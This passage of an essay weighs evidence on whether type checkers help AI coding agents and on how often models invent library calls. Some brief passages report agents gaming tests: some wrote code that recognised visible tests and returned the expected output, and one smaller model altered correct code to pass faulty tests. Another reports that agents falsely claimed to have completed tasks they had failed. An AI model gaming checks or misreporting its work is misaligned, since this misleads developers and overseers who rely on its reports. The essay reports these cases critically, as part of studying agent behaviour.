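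She also points out that TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most used language on GitHub. TypeScript.fm's *Nuxt DevTools V4, It's JS Engine Season, and TypeScript Still #1* (2026) reports that TypeScript still held first place in late 2026, and that by then agents were starting more than 40% of pull requests. Its popularity is weak evidence that agents do better in typed languages, because several popular web frameworks set up new projects in TypeScript by default, and GitHub itself describes the link with AI as a correlation.

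Many respected programmers share this view, though few people who repeat it have tested it. Nazarova's *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (2026) quotes Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, who expects AI to favour strongly typed languages, and Simon Willison, who wrote in February 2026 that he may be coming around to type hints.

### Catching errors and finishing tasks

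A type checker can catch many errors without helping an agent finish more tasks. Suppose an agent working without a checker makes a serious type error in 20 of 100 tasks, then finds and fixes 18 of those errors by running the program or its tests. A checker that reports all 20 can save at most 2 tasks. It may also cause the agent to fail other tasks, if its reports lead to unrelated repairs.

The change in the success rate is roughly

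G = t × (1 − s) × f − d

where t is the share of tasks in which the agent makes a type error that would cause it to fail, s is the chance that it finds and fixes the error without a checker, f is the chance that it fixes an error it would otherwise have missed once the checker reports it, and d is the share of tasks it loses because the checker distracts it or uses up its time. In the example, t is 0.20 and s is 0.90, so G can't exceed 0.02.

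GitHub's argument is about t and f. The experiments suggest that s and d matter just as much.

### Adding a checker to Python

The best evidence for type checking comes from the team at Meta that develops Pyrefly, a type checker for Python. In a talk at PyCon US (Pyrefly, *Talk*, 2026), the team described two experiments in which agents attempted the same kinds of tasks with and without a type checker. Tests determined whether the agents succeeded.

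| | Meta's internal benchmark | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Mostly well typed | Older open-source projects with few type hints |
| Type checker | Pyre, Meta's earlier checker | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 |
| Effect of the checker | Success rose from about 80% to 84% | No meaningful change |

In the well-typed code, the agents also took fewer steps, explored less and generally finished sooner. In the poorly typed code, the checker reported many problems unrelated to the task, such as import errors and mismatched signatures in neighbouring code, and the agents often started fixing those instead. In terms of the formula, d cancelled out any benefit from the checker.

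The team concludes that type checking helps only when the code is well typed. This is reasonable, but the two experiments also used different projects, checkers and models, any of which could explain part of the difference in results. The team also wonders whether the gain came from its particular checker or from how it filtered the errors, and would like to repeat the test on well-typed open-source code.

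A gain of four percentage points is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 500 independent runs in each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly five points, although using the same tasks in both conditions reduces it. Meta's team also makes a type checker, so it has an interest in the result.

The experiment also tested a narrower claim than GitHub's, because the type hints in Meta's internal code were there whether or not the checker ran. An agent without the checker could still read `orders: list[Order]` and learn what the list contained. The four points therefore measure only the value of the checker's error messages, and the hints may have helped both groups.

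### When to show an agent its errors

Meta's team found that the way it delivered the errors mattered at least as much as the errors themselves. Models generally didn't use a type checker when they were just told it was available, so the team had to build a small agent that ran the checker automatically and made sure the model dealt with the results.

Checking after every edit worked best. When the checker ran only once, at the end of a task, the models never went back to fix anything. Frequent checks also prevented what the team calls "search spirals", in which a model re-examines the same code after each edit to confirm that it is right. Even a report of zero errors helped, because it gave the model evidence that its edits were working.

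The models responded better when the errors arrived as a separate step in the conversation than when the software attached them to the confirmation of an edit. Claude fixed nearly every error it saw, so irrelevant errors easily distracted it from the task. GPT Codex focused on the original task and had to be pushed to address type errors at all. A team using Claude would therefore want to filter the errors more strictly, though the Pyrefly team expects this behavior to change with newer models.

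This makes negative results harder to interpret. If an agent gains nothing from a typed language, types may be useless to it, or it may never have run the type checker.

### Ten languages and a Rails app

The strongest evidence against the common view comes from Evil Martians, a software consultancy that does much of its work in Ruby, a dynamic language. It built the official benchmark of coding agents for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Irina Nazarova, its chief executive, published the results, runs and scripts in November 2026.

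The firm first looked at public benchmarks of real issues in six typed languages (TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java, C and C++) and four dynamic ones (JavaScript, Python, Ruby and PHP). At the same level of difficulty, agents solved about 65% of the tasks in both groups, and 67% in Python. After the firm corrected the benchmarks' labels, TypeScript did no better than JavaScript in any of three benchmarks.

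Those averages come from different projects. An issue in a Python web framework has little in common with one in a Rust command-line tool, so the tie depends on how well the adjustment for difficulty worked. The tie is stronger evidence against a large advantage for typed languages on this sort of task than against an advantage of three or four points.

Agents also made little use of the type checker. They ran `tsc`, the TypeScript compiler, in only one TypeScript run out of ten. Some had a plugin that connects Claude Code to a language server, the program that reports errors in an editor as the code changes, but their edits bypassed it. This agrees with Meta's finding that models tend to ignore tools they are merely told about.

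In the firm's own runs, type errors took up less than 1% of the agents' time. One agent spent 13 minutes on a single check in a web browser, which was more time than agents spent on all the Ruby type errors in twelve Rails runs. This suggests that fixing type errors faster would save very little time. The finished code may still have contained type errors, since an agent spends no time on errors it doesn't discover.

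The firm then ran a more controlled test, with 104 runs on three versions of a single Rails app. One version was plain Ruby, one added types through Sorbet, a type checker for Ruby, and one added them through RBS, a format for describing Ruby types in separate files. This time the firm instructed the agents to check types, and they did.

| Version of the app | Tasks solved | Share of time spent on type tools |
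|---|---|---|
| Plain Ruby | 58% | None |
| With Sorbet or RBS | 57–61% | 20–28% |

The agents in the typed versions spent at least a fifth of their time on type tools and solved about as many tasks as the agents without them. But if the 104 runs were spread evenly, each version had only about 35. The margin of error on the difference between two versions would then be about 23 percentage points, which would hide a gain as large as Meta's. Ruby's type tools are also less widely used than TypeScript or Python's type hints, so models have probably seen fewer examples of them.

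The two companies' results are therefore compatible. Both are consistent with type checking giving agents a small benefit when the code is well typed and the agent sees the errors promptly, and roughly none otherwise. Each company's result also suits its business, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the experiments.

### A small copy of Git, 600 times

*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* reports that types made the agent slower. Yusuke Endoh, who wrote it, is one of the developers of Ruby, and he warns readers about that bias. In March 2026 he had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, write a simplified version of Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code.

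The agent first wrote four basic commands from a specification, with a set of tests to pass, and then added four more. Endoh used 13 languages, plus a version of Python in which the agent had to satisfy the type checker mypy in strict mode and a version of Ruby with another type checker, Steep. The agent attempted each phase 20 times in each of the 15 setups, for a total of 600 runs.

| Setup | Types checked before running? | Average time for both phases | Average cost |
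|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | No | 73 s | $0.36 |
| Python | No | 75 s | $0.38 |
| JavaScript | No | 81 s | $0.39 |
| Go | Yes | 102 s | $0.50 |
| Rust | Yes | 114 s | $0.54 |
| Java | Yes | 115 s | $0.50 |
| Python with mypy | Yes | 125 s | $0.57 |
| OCaml | Yes | 128 s | $0.58 |
| Perl | No | 130 s | $0.55 |
| Scheme | No | 131 s | $0.60 |
| TypeScript | Yes | 133 s | $0.62 |
| Lua | No | 144 s | $0.58 |
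| C | Yes | 156 s | $0.74 |
| Haskell | Yes | 174 s | $0.74 |
| Ruby with Steep | Yes | 187 s | $0.84 |

Endoh writes that typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. That is true compared with Ruby, Python and JavaScript, the three fastest languages. But Perl, Scheme and Lua are also dynamic, and all three took longer than Go, Rust and Java, so the absence of types can't be the only reason the top three were so fast.

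The comparisons within a language are more informative. Adding mypy to Python raised the time by about two thirds. The programs grew from 235 lines to 326, and the agent needed more rounds of commands and replies. Adding Steep to Ruby made the work take two and a half times as long. TypeScript took almost twice as long as JavaScript in the first phase but only 1.4 times as long in the second, so part of the first-phase gap probably came from creating configuration files for a new project.

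The experiment could measure the overhead of types but hardly their benefit, because all but three of the 600 runs passed the tests, which left almost no room for a type checker to raise the success rate. Endoh accepts that the dynamically typed programs may contain type errors in code that the tests never ran. He argues that an agent that often made such errors would make logical errors about as often, and that a type checker wouldn't solve that problem.

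He also agrees that types may be an advantage in larger programs. The benchmark's programs had a few hundred lines, and InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* quotes a commenter who doubted that many useful prototypes are so small. Another objected that saving time at the start isn't worth it if the code is harder to change later. The benchmark didn't measure how hard the code was to change.

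### The agent that blamed the tests

The three failures were in typed languages, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh suggested that difficult languages might be harder for agents. In one of the failed Rust runs, the agent reported that the tests were wrong. Endoh called this a hallucination because other Rust runs passed them.

The agent was apparently right. Another programmer went through the benchmark's code in August 2026 and found that one test looked for the finished program in the wrong folder. The first Rust programs failed the test because that folder was empty. Later, an agent working in Go worked around the problem by putting a link to its own program there. From then on, the test ran that Go program for every language instead of the programs the other agents had written. When the programmer tested the Rust programs properly, they all passed.

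Two other tests passed whether or not the value they checked was correct. Many programs also left out large parts of the specification and still passed every test. So the benchmark provides no evidence that Rust led to more failures, and passing all the tests doesn't show that a program met the specification. The faults affect the times and costs less, although a program that skips half the specification is quicker to write.

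### Larger programs

The same programmer then tried two much larger tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first, agents had to write a complete decoder for zstd, a compression format, from its official description. They had no internet access and couldn't see the tests.

At the medium effort setting, agents wrote more correct programs at lower cost in the common dynamic languages than in the typed ones. At the highest setting this pattern disappeared, and slightly more of the best results came from typed languages. A study that tested only one setting could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on which setting it used.

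The second task was to reproduce Pandoc, a program that converts documents from one format to another. This time the agents had a set of tests, and a separate hidden set determined the score. The hidden tests were necessary because some agents wrote code that recognised a visible test and returned the expected output. Neither typed nor dynamic languages had a clear lead in score or cost.

On both tasks, agents tended to do better in popular languages than in obscure ones. Other differences often came from a detail of one language. For example, at medium effort, 36 of 40 zstd decoders in Clojure, a dynamic language, failed a test, largely because a standard way of converting numbers to bytes rejects anything above 127. That is little evidence about dynamic languages in general, and at the highest effort only 5 of 40 failed.

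These trials were quick and unpolished. Agents had built most of the test setup, which needed corrections for more than 100 faults, such as outdated tools for some languages and extra hints for others. More faults probably remain. Two tasks are too few to rank languages, but they are enough to show that neither group always does better.

### What tests already catch

Type checkers catch many invented methods, but agents gain little from using the checkers. One likely reason is that agents find most of these errors anyway when they run the tests. The checker reports them a few seconds earlier, but the agent ends up with the same program.

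*Executable but Unfaithful* reports that language models working without a repair loop produced runnable tests less often in Java than in Python, because one wrong type, import or method name stops a Java file from compiling. Everything that coding agents delivered compiled in both languages, and their Java tests passed 27 to 45 percentage points more often than those of the models alone. The agents' repair loop removed most of Java's disadvantage, and such loops probably remove much of Python's too.

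Nearly every result above comes from a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether an agent succeeded. If an error is on a line that no test runs, such as the branch for closed accounts in the shop's `amount_due`, the Python program still counts as a success. The TypeScript compiler would have caught the error, but the score doesn't reflect that advantage. GitHub's claim is about surprises in code that people go on to use, which these benchmarks can't measure.

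In the Pandoc trial, for example, agents wrote versions in C and C++, where a program can read memory that doesn't belong to it. A brief search afterwards found errors of this kind in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs, though they hadn't affected the programs' scores. Rust's compiler is designed to reject most such errors, and finding and fixing them all in C would have made the C programs more expensive than the Rust ones.

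### Weaker models and unfamiliar languages

Types also can't help much if the model makes few type errors. In the Shplait repair experiment, detailed type error messages helped the small model far more than they helped Claude Haiku 4.5, which seldom needed them when the names were intact.

Something similar may have happened at a company that replaced Claude Opus with a weaker model run on the company's own computers. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that the share of commits (saved sets of changes) that fixed earlier mistakes rose from 48% to 87% in Python but only from 42% to 63% in TypeScript. The paper's explanation is that the TypeScript compiler caught some of the weaker model's mistakes before they reached a commit.

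That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one company, with 48 TypeScript commits and 95 Python commits in the first period, and the product used the two languages for different purposes. A fix can also correct a logical error that no type checker would catch.

A model's familiarity with a language also matters. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could see and run all the tests. The table shows how many problems each model solved at some point during its run, and how many tokens it produced relative to Python on the same problems.

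| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in Java / Rust / OCaml | Tokens relative to Python: Java / Rust / OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 / 98 / 97 | 1.30 / 1.36 / 1.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 97 / 97 / 99 | 1.34 / 1.57 / 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 96 / 96 / 95 | 1.18 / 1.16 / 1.28 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84 | 79 / 84 / 77 | 1.21 / 1.20 / 1.69 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 82 / 86 / 62 | 0.85 / 1.07 / 1.44 |

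The three stronger models did about equally well in every language, so the main difference was cost. Only Gemma in OCaml fell far behind, and 92% of its failed attempts there didn't compile. On one problem it had the right algorithm from the start but went through 14 unsuccessful revisions, some identical to earlier ones, before it found the type error. Its program then passed every test.

Wu and colleagues think the amount of training data explains Gemma's trouble with OCaml better than the language's strict types do. Java is typed too, and Gemma did fine in it. They can't inspect the data behind commercial models, but one large public collection has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. The extra tokens Gemma used in OCaml went into getting the programs to compile, since the finished programs were no longer than those in Java or Rust.

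Some of the agents put off using the unfamiliar language. GPT-5.5 tried out ideas in Python on 27% of the OCaml problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns in Python on one problem, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt.

Training data doesn't explain everything. Four of the five models also needed more tokens for Java than for Python, even though the public collection contains about as much Java as Python. Java programs are longer, and the compiler requires declarations that Python doesn't. The same extra work probably accounts for much of the overhead of adding mypy to Endoh's Python programs.

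### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Python and Rust differ in their types, their libraries, the length of their code and how much of each language the model saw in training. When the tasks come from real projects, the tasks also differ. A better experiment would keep the project the same and change only the types.

TypeScript is well suited to this because removing its types leaves working JavaScript. An experimenter could take a large TypeScript project and give agents the same tasks in three versions:

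| Version | Types in the code | Checker runs after every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Untyped | No | No |
| Typed, without a checker | Yes | No |
| Typed, with a checker | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first two versions would show how much an agent gains from reading types, and comparing the last two would show how much it gains from the error messages. Meta's experiment covered only the second comparison. The Rails experiment changed both the code and the instructions, so it can't show which of them mattered.

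Everything else should stay the same. The official Rails benchmark (Ruby on Rails, 2026) does this by using one simple agent, one set of limits and hidden tests throughout, and changing only the model. To find out how much the tests already catch, the experimenter could also let half the agents run a good set of tests and give the others none. If types matter mostly where tests are missing, the agents without tests should gain more from types. Repeating the experiment with a strong and a weak model would show whether types help stronger models less.

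Graders should also look for errors that the tests missed. The experimenter could add the types back to the finished JavaScript and run a type checker on it, and people could review a sample by hand. Otherwise, untyped code that calls invented methods would again be graded as correct if the tests never ran those lines.

Such an experiment would need about 1,450 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 84%, or somewhat fewer if every version gets the same tasks. It would also slightly favour the untyped version, because programmers chose the project's names and structure with types in mind. A project that began in JavaScript might be messier, or might explain more in its comments.

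### Refactoring and unfamiliar libraries

So far, agents have mostly attempted tasks other than those where types should help most. The clearest example of a task where types should help is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Suppose the shop starts selling abroad, and `amountDue` has to return an amount and a currency instead of a plain number. In TypeScript, a developer changes the declared return type, and the compiler lists the places that still treat the result as a number. In plain Python, an agent has to search for every call and rely on the tests to cover any it misses.

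*Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development* (Into, 2026) says that agents frequently miss such calls, and recommends type checking as a compromise between quick style checks and slow tests. The argument is sensible, but none of the experiments above isolated this kind of work. Meta's team points out that most SWE-bench tasks have little to do with types. A fair test would use changes that affect dozens of files, and would count the calls each agent left unchanged.

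These comparisons also mostly leave out unfamiliar libraries. Endoh deliberately chose a task that needed no outside libraries, and contest problems rarely need any. Yet models are most likely to invent methods when they use code they haven't seen, such as a company's private library or one that changed last month. In the Rust experiments by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, about half of Claude Opus 4.8's first attempts to use recently changed functions failed to compile, a much higher error rate than that of strong models on contest problems. Nobody has yet run the same test in a dynamic language, where an agent would have to discover each outdated call by running it.

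## Do models invent less, or is more of it caught?

Programmers seem to complain less about models inventing methods than they did in early 2025, when Willison was answering developers who gave up on a model the first time it invented one. This is only an impression, because the large surveys don't count such complaints separately. If it is right, newer models may be inventing fewer methods, or coding agents may be catching more of them before a programmer sees the code.

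In the formula for expected harm, the first explanation is that r, the number of inventions per task, has fallen, and the second is that d, the share caught in time, has risen. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a new model.

| Explanation | The model answers without tools | The same model can run its code |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | It invents much less than older models did | The finished code improves only a little, because there was little to catch |
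| Checks in the loop | It invents about as much as older models did | Most of the inventions disappear from the finished code |

Both explanations could be partly true. They are also hard to separate, because companies use checkers to train the models.

### Training on test results

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a checker computes, such as whether a program passed its tests. Training with one takes four steps:

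1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. The training software runs the tests on each program and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in better-than-average programs become more likely and those in worse-than-average programs become less likely.

In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, the size of the adjustment depends on the program's advantage:

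Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

where Rᵢ is the reward for program i. Suppose the model writes 8 programs and 2 of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A program that passes has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and one that fails has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Rare outcomes get the largest adjustments. If 7 of the 8 programs pass, the single failure has an advantage of −2.65. If all 8 pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

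Suppose three of the six failed programs called `orders.sumBy`. Training makes `sumBy` slightly less likely after `orders.`, and does the same to everything else in those programs. The correct parts also appear in programs that pass, so over thousands of tasks the increases and decreases in their probability tend to cancel out, while a method that doesn't exist keeps getting less likely.

This works only if the tests run the invented call. If no test closes an account, a version of `amountDue` that calls `sumBy` in that branch can pass and get +1.73, which makes the invention more likely. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 all trained with feedback from running code. It warns that many of the tests used for such training are unreliable because models wrote them, and that the reward can't distinguish between two passing attempts.

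A model trained this way may invent less even when it later answers without any tools, so some of the improvement in unaided models could also come from checkers. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much, because a new model usually differs from the last one in its data and size as well as its training.

### Why guessing still pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model trained to score well will guess.

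"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' inventions to pretraining. If a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones, the statistics of learning from text will lead it to produce some false ones. The paper proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored so that they stop penalising uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to decline.

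Tests have the same flaw as the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A model that replies "I don't know this library" produces no working program, so it gets a reward of 0, the same as if it had invented a method. Test-based training therefore doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance and might even discourage it from doing so.

But a model that can run its code can test a guess, which is better than admitting ignorance. During training, it can try `orders.sumBy`, read the error and use `reduce` instead. The final program passes, so training reinforces both the correct call and the habit of checking. A model answering a factual question from memory has no similar way to test its guess. The names of common functions also recur in thousands of programming tasks, so the model gets many corrections, whereas an obscure fact may never come up again.

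### Invented calls across model generations

The best evidence on unaided models comes from *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools or extended reasoning. The models had to fill in a missing library call in code from a real project in one task, and name a function from a description in another. The researchers checked each answer against a record of every function the libraries had documented across 29 versions.

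The table shows how often the models named a function that did not appear in any recorded version of PyTorch. It covers only functions that PyTorch had added, changed or removed, which are harder than average.

| Older and newer model | Filling in a call | Naming a function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.5 | 15.6% → 3.7% | 29.3% → 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6% → 11.3% | 44.9% → 28.1% |
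| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% → 11.8% | 14.9% → 9.7% |

OpenAI's models improved the most, and nearly all of the improvement came between GPT-5.1, which invented 15.9% of the missing calls, and GPT-5.4, which invented 4.1%. In all three libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better than its predecessor at naming functions but invented more calls in real code. Larger models also did better, with the largest Qwen3.5 model inventing 18.3% of the missing PyTorch calls and the smallest 30.3%.

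As models invent fewer functions, a larger share of their remaining errors involve functions that exist. When GPT-5.5 filled in NumPy calls, 13.0% of its answers were real functions other than the one the programmer had used, and 1.2% were unknown functions. Some of the 13.0% may have been acceptable alternatives, but the rest are mistakes of a kind that type checkers often accept.

The models did worse on functions from recent versions of a library, and stating the version in the prompt didn't help. Even the strongest models were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on functions that had changed than on stable ones.

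Results are worse for less familiar code. Churilov found that models in 2026 invented package names about as often as commercial models had in 2024. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2026 to write extensions for Android Lint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Android apps. In each of the 113 tasks, the model was given an English description of a rule, such as a warning against predictable random numbers, and had to write a program that enforced it.

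In 31% of all first, unaided attempts, the compiler reported a name it could not find or a method that didn't fit Android Lint's framework. The rate ranged from 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41% for Kimi K2.7 Code. These errors accounted for 53% of the failures to compile. A few may have been forgotten imports, which can produce the same error message.

Libraries that change quickly cause similar trouble. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 Python files that models such as Mistral and DeepSeek had written for new frameworks like LangChain, which programmers use to build applications around language models. They found import errors in 84 of the files and 228 errors in total. They classed only 28 of the errors as hallucinated. Another 93 named a real component but looked for it in the wrong place, often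 because the library had moved it. Python rejects these imports too, so probably closer to half of the errors relied on something missing from the installed library.

GPT-5.2 made the same kind of mistake when the researchers asked it for a program that answers questions about a PDF. Three of its import statements didn't work with the current version of LangChain. One was for a real class, `PyPDFLoader`, but named a module that no longer contained it.

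The problem may be even worse for requests to web services. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) found that nearly a third of open models' answers used an invented endpoint, the address at which a service accepts a particular request. Code Llama 70B, from early 2024, did best on one set of tasks, with 30% right. Several newer models failed to produce any code that ran, so their lower scores don't prove that they know fewer endpoints. A compiler can't catch an invented endpoint, because endpoints are usually just text in the program. The error appears only when the program sends the request.

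So some unaided models now invent far fewer calls to popular libraries, but even recent ones invent many when the library is obscure or has just changed.

### Giving the same model a compiler and documentation

Fakorede and colleagues also gave their four models error messages from the compiler and the tests. In some runs, they gave all four models excerpts from Android Lint's documentation as well. Each cell below shows the share of tasks for which the model wrote a program that compiled, then the share for which it wrote one that passed every test.

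| Model | One attempt | Five separate attempts | Up to five attempts with feedback | Feedback and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% / 33.1% | 85.0% / 47.8% | 93.8% / 66.4% | 99.1% / 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.2% / 34.3% | 89.4% / 61.1% | 95.6% / 80.5% | 99.1% / 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 24.6% / 13.3% | 61.1% / 38.1% | 77.0% / 49.6% | 92.0% / 69.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 26.5% / 14.3% | 54.9% / 31.9% | 74.3% / 50.4% | 94.7% / 56.6% |

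When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a single unaided attempt at each task, more than a third of its programs failed to compile. With feedback and documentation, it produced a program that compiled for all but one of the 113 tasks.

Some of this gain came from having more attempts. Five separate attempts cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's compile failure rate from 37.5% to 15.0%, and feedback cut it to 6.2%. But even separate attempts depend on a checker, since somebody has to run the compiler to find out which of the five programs compile.

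The researchers say that the difference between separate attempts and feedback doesn't isolate the effect of repair, because they used a less random setting when the models received feedback. The feedback also included failure messages from the same tests that determined the score, although the models never saw the tests themselves. A developer with only a description of the rule would have no such messages to give the model.

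The documentation comparison is cleaner because the other settings stayed the same. With feedback and a general developer guide, 54 of 452 runs ended without a program that compiled. Adding reference entries for Android Lint's functions reduced this to 17. The entries supplied missing names but not the logic of the rule, and they had no measurable effect on whether the programs that compiled passed their tests.

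Of the programs that compiled but never passed, 87% missed a problem they should have reported. For example, a check for predictable random numbers might recognise a fixed starting value written as a number but overlook one stored under a name. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 16 such programs left at the end, and it fixed none of them when the researchers gave it five more attempts at each.

Documentation and checking also helped with the fast-changing Python frameworks. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that finds the relevant documentation, writes the code and validates the result. It reduced library errors by 38% to 55% across five models, including GPT-5. Models don't always use the documentation they receive. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examined 195 failures in which the prompt had included an updated description of a function. In 82 of them, the model wrote code as if the description weren't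 there.

For bugs in existing projects, the gain from running code seems smaller. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, but the study concludes that running code had limited benefits for repair. One likely reason is that an agent can copy working calls to most of the functions it needs from elsewhere in the project. The Android Lint tasks gave agents much less code to copy.

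The quality of the tests matters as well. *ExecCritic* (2026) gave agents different sets of tests to guide their repairs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Tests available to guide the repair | GPT-5.6 | Qwen-3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No added tests | 81.5% | 61.2% |
| Tests written by the same model | 85.7% | 57.3% |
| Tests written by GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 89.7% | 69.4% |

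The smaller model did worse with its own tests than with none, presumably because it changed correct code to pass faulty tests. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score by only 0.7 points, while the benchmark's tests raised it by 11.8. This experiment measures the value of better tests, not of running code in general.

None of these studies isolates how much checking has contributed to the fall in complaints. Cipollone and colleagues compared several generations of models without giving them a checker, while Fakorede and colleagues used checkers but tested only one generation. The experiments with type checkers don't answer the question either, because they measured how many tasks agents completed, not how many functions they invented. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give old and new models the same tasks, with and without a checker, and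 count the invented calls left in the finished code.

The available results suggest that both explanations are partly right and that their importance depends on the library. With PyTorch, a programmer who moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 would see far fewer inventions even without a compiler. With Android Lint, most of the reduction in inventions still comes from the compiler and the documentation.

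### Why agents fail in 2026

If agents catch most of the functions they invent, invented functions should rarely cause them to fail. Recent failure analyses are consistent with this, but their main categories describe the stage at which the work went wrong, so they don't measure what share of failures came from invented functions.

Agents working on large projects often fail to find the right code to change. *LoLBench* (2026) examined the failures of 28 agents and split each failure among its apparent causes. Finding the right code accounted for the equivalent of 30.9 failures per agent on average, and editing it for 25.3. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed runs into five types, including failing to locate the fault, checking the work badly and writing an incorrect repair. Invented functions aren't a separate type, though they could cause an incorrect repair.

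Other failures come from inadequate checking. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) covers very long tasks, and a language model classified its 526 failures. Code that didn't work and agents that ran out of time made up 73% of them. All but two of the 526 showed signs that the agent had not validated its work properly. Better testing might have exposed the defects, including any invented calls, before the agent submitted its code.

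*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 runs with seven leading models, describes most failures as epistemic, meaning they concern what the agent knows or believes. They usually begin early and stay hidden until it is too late to recover. Believing in a nonexistent function and misreading the task would both count as epistemic failures, but an invented function is unlikely to stay hidden for long if the agent runs the line that calls it.

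*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) asked models to work out what a function does by trying inputs. It attributes just 0.7% of three strong models' failures to hallucination, which meant referring to an example they had never seen. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often models invent functions. Over 90% of the failures came from faulty reasoning or from trying too few inputs.

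The newest models still fail often when they have to build on their own earlier work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of the steps, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 51% and Grok 4.7 failed 86%. The agents typically stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. Lack of time was seldom the problem, since only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In many cases the agent's log already contained evidence of the defect, but the agent had dismissed it or stopped anyway.

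Agents that failed a task often reported that they had completed it. A compiler can't check such a report because it is prose, and a developer who relies on it may not discover the mistake until much later.

### What developers report

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest surveys of developers. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 66% of respondents said they had been frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". The next most common complaint, at 45%, was that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Code that calls an invented method could be "almost right", but so could code with an ordinary bug, and the survey didn't separate the two.

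Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked when developers trust what AI tools produce.

| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

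Nearly half therefore make their trust depend on being able to check the result, which is how Willison advises people to use these tools.

Stack Overflow reports that trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but the comparison is unreliable because the question changed. In 2025 respondents rated AI's accuracy on a scale from high trust to high distrust, and 46% distrusted it while 33% trusted it. In 2026 respondents chose the circumstances in which they would trust AI, and Stack Overflow added together everyone who trusted it in some circumstances, so the 87% includes people who trust it only with low-risk tasks. On a more similar pair of questions, about attitudes to using AI at work, the share with a favourable view rose only from 60% to 62%.

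Developers also use AI most for work they can check. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers rely on. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by a company that sells programming courses, adds that about 75% rated AI useful for implementation but only 35% rated it useful for communication. This gap may be partly because a compiler can't check an email, though developers may have other reasons to write their own.

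These surveys reach only people who choose to answer them, and their definitions change. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that the 2026 survey reworded its question about AI use and stopped asking respondents whether they were professional developers. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its archive of answers to AI companies as a way to make their products more trustworthy. One of its main findings in 2026 was that 93% of respondents want AI tools to cite their sources.

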